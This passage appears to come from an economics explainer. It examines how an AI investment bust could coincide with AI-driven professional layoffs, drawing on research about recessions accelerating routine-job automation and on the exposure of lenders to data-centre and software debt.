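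According to the Bank of England, investors' expectations of AI companies' future earnings swung repeatedly between July and November 2026, which added to financial market volatility. But falling share prices alone may not reduce spending much. Furman found that households had not spent much more as their shares rose, and so would not need to cut back sharply if prices fell.

The bond market could slow AI investment more directly. A company borrowing $1 billion at 15% instead of 9.6% pays an extra $54 million a year in interest, and at that rate many projects would no longer be worth funding. If AI companies cut their investment by $300 billion a year, and half of that would have gone on imports such as chips made in Taiwan, spending on American output would fall by $150 billion a year. That is what about 800,000 average American workers produce in a year, less than a tenth of the number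 of jobs lost in 2008–2010. Electricians, builders and factory workers would probably be hit hardest at first.

A technology company that has committed to paying for ten years of computing capacity can lay off staff more easily than it can cancel that commitment. If its income is lower than expected, payroll is one of the few large costs it can still cut, so office workers could lose their jobs.

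### Do recessions speed up automation?

A recession of this kind might also make companies replace people sooner. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine occupations, in which workers follow set procedures, such as clerical work and operating machines. Essentially all of the decline in these jobs in the United States since the 1980s came in recessions, and the jobs did not come back afterwards. This is why total employment recovered slowly after the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2007–09.

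In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn studied about 100 million online job advertisements. In cities that the 2007–2009 recession hit harder, employers began asking for more education, experience and computer skills, especially for routine office jobs. The higher requirements lasted until at least the end of 2015, when workers were much harder to find, which suggests employers weren't just taking advantage of a large supply of applicants. The companies that raised their requirements also invested more in equipment, so they seem to have used the recession to reorganise work they might otherwise have left alone for years.

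Companies have good reasons to wait for a recession before replacing workers with software. Reorganising disrupts production, and the disruption costs less when orders are low. Managers already laying people off can also choose not to refill the jobs that software could do. And a company struggling to pay its lenders may have to cut jobs.

Other countries' experience suggests this is not a general rule. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), examined 71 recessions in 17 countries. Employment did not recover unusually slowly in industries that relied on routine work or adopted robots. The American pattern may therefore depend on how easily employers there can dismiss people, or on the particular recessions in the data. Professional jobs also mostly kept growing during the period Jaimovich and Siu studied. AI could make some professional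 work as easy to automate as clerical work used to be, but that is an extrapolation from their results.

### How the two shocks could arrive together

An insurer or fund that has lent to both software companies and data centres seems to have some protection whether or not AI succeeds. If AI replaces many professionals, its software loans may lose money, but the data centres should be full. If AI disappoints, its data-centre loans lose money, but the software companies keep their customers.

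| | AI investment holds up | AI investment collapses |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces few professionals | Little damage from either source | Builders and suppliers lose jobs, and AI lenders lose money |
| AI replaces many professionals | Professionals lose jobs, and software lenders lose money | All of these workers and lenders suffer at once |

The bottom right corner is the dangerous one, and it is plausible. AI companies could build too many data centres and compete so hard on price that they can't repay their debts, while their customers use the cheap computing to replace staff. Flight's argument that expensive computing would slow layoffs would then fail. Something similar happened after the telecommunications bust of 2001, when companies that had laid too much fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, but the cable remained and internet capacity became very cheap. Chips wear out and go out of date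 much faster than cable, though, so the cheap computing might last only a few years. Suppliers that had been selling AI at a loss might also raise their prices once investors stopped covering the losses.

An AI investment bust and mass white-collar layoffs are more likely to coincide because of their timing. Growing AI investment creates jobs and supports demand, which may hide some of the damage from automation. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, weak spending by workers becomes a serious problem only when the investment boom fades. If a bust also made employers automate faster, the economy would lose both the jobs that depended on AI investment and a larger number of professional jobs within a year or two.

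The losses would also fall on some of the same lenders. The Federal Reserve says high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt vehicles hold the riskier debt from data-centre projects. Business development companies and life insurers have also lent to software companies. A life insurer that could absorb losses on either kind of debt might have to sell bonds if both came in the same year.

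Central banks would probably respond to an investment bust by cutting interest rates, which would help homeowners with adjustable loans, software companies and anyone trying to sell a house. The inflation of late 2026 could limit those cuts.
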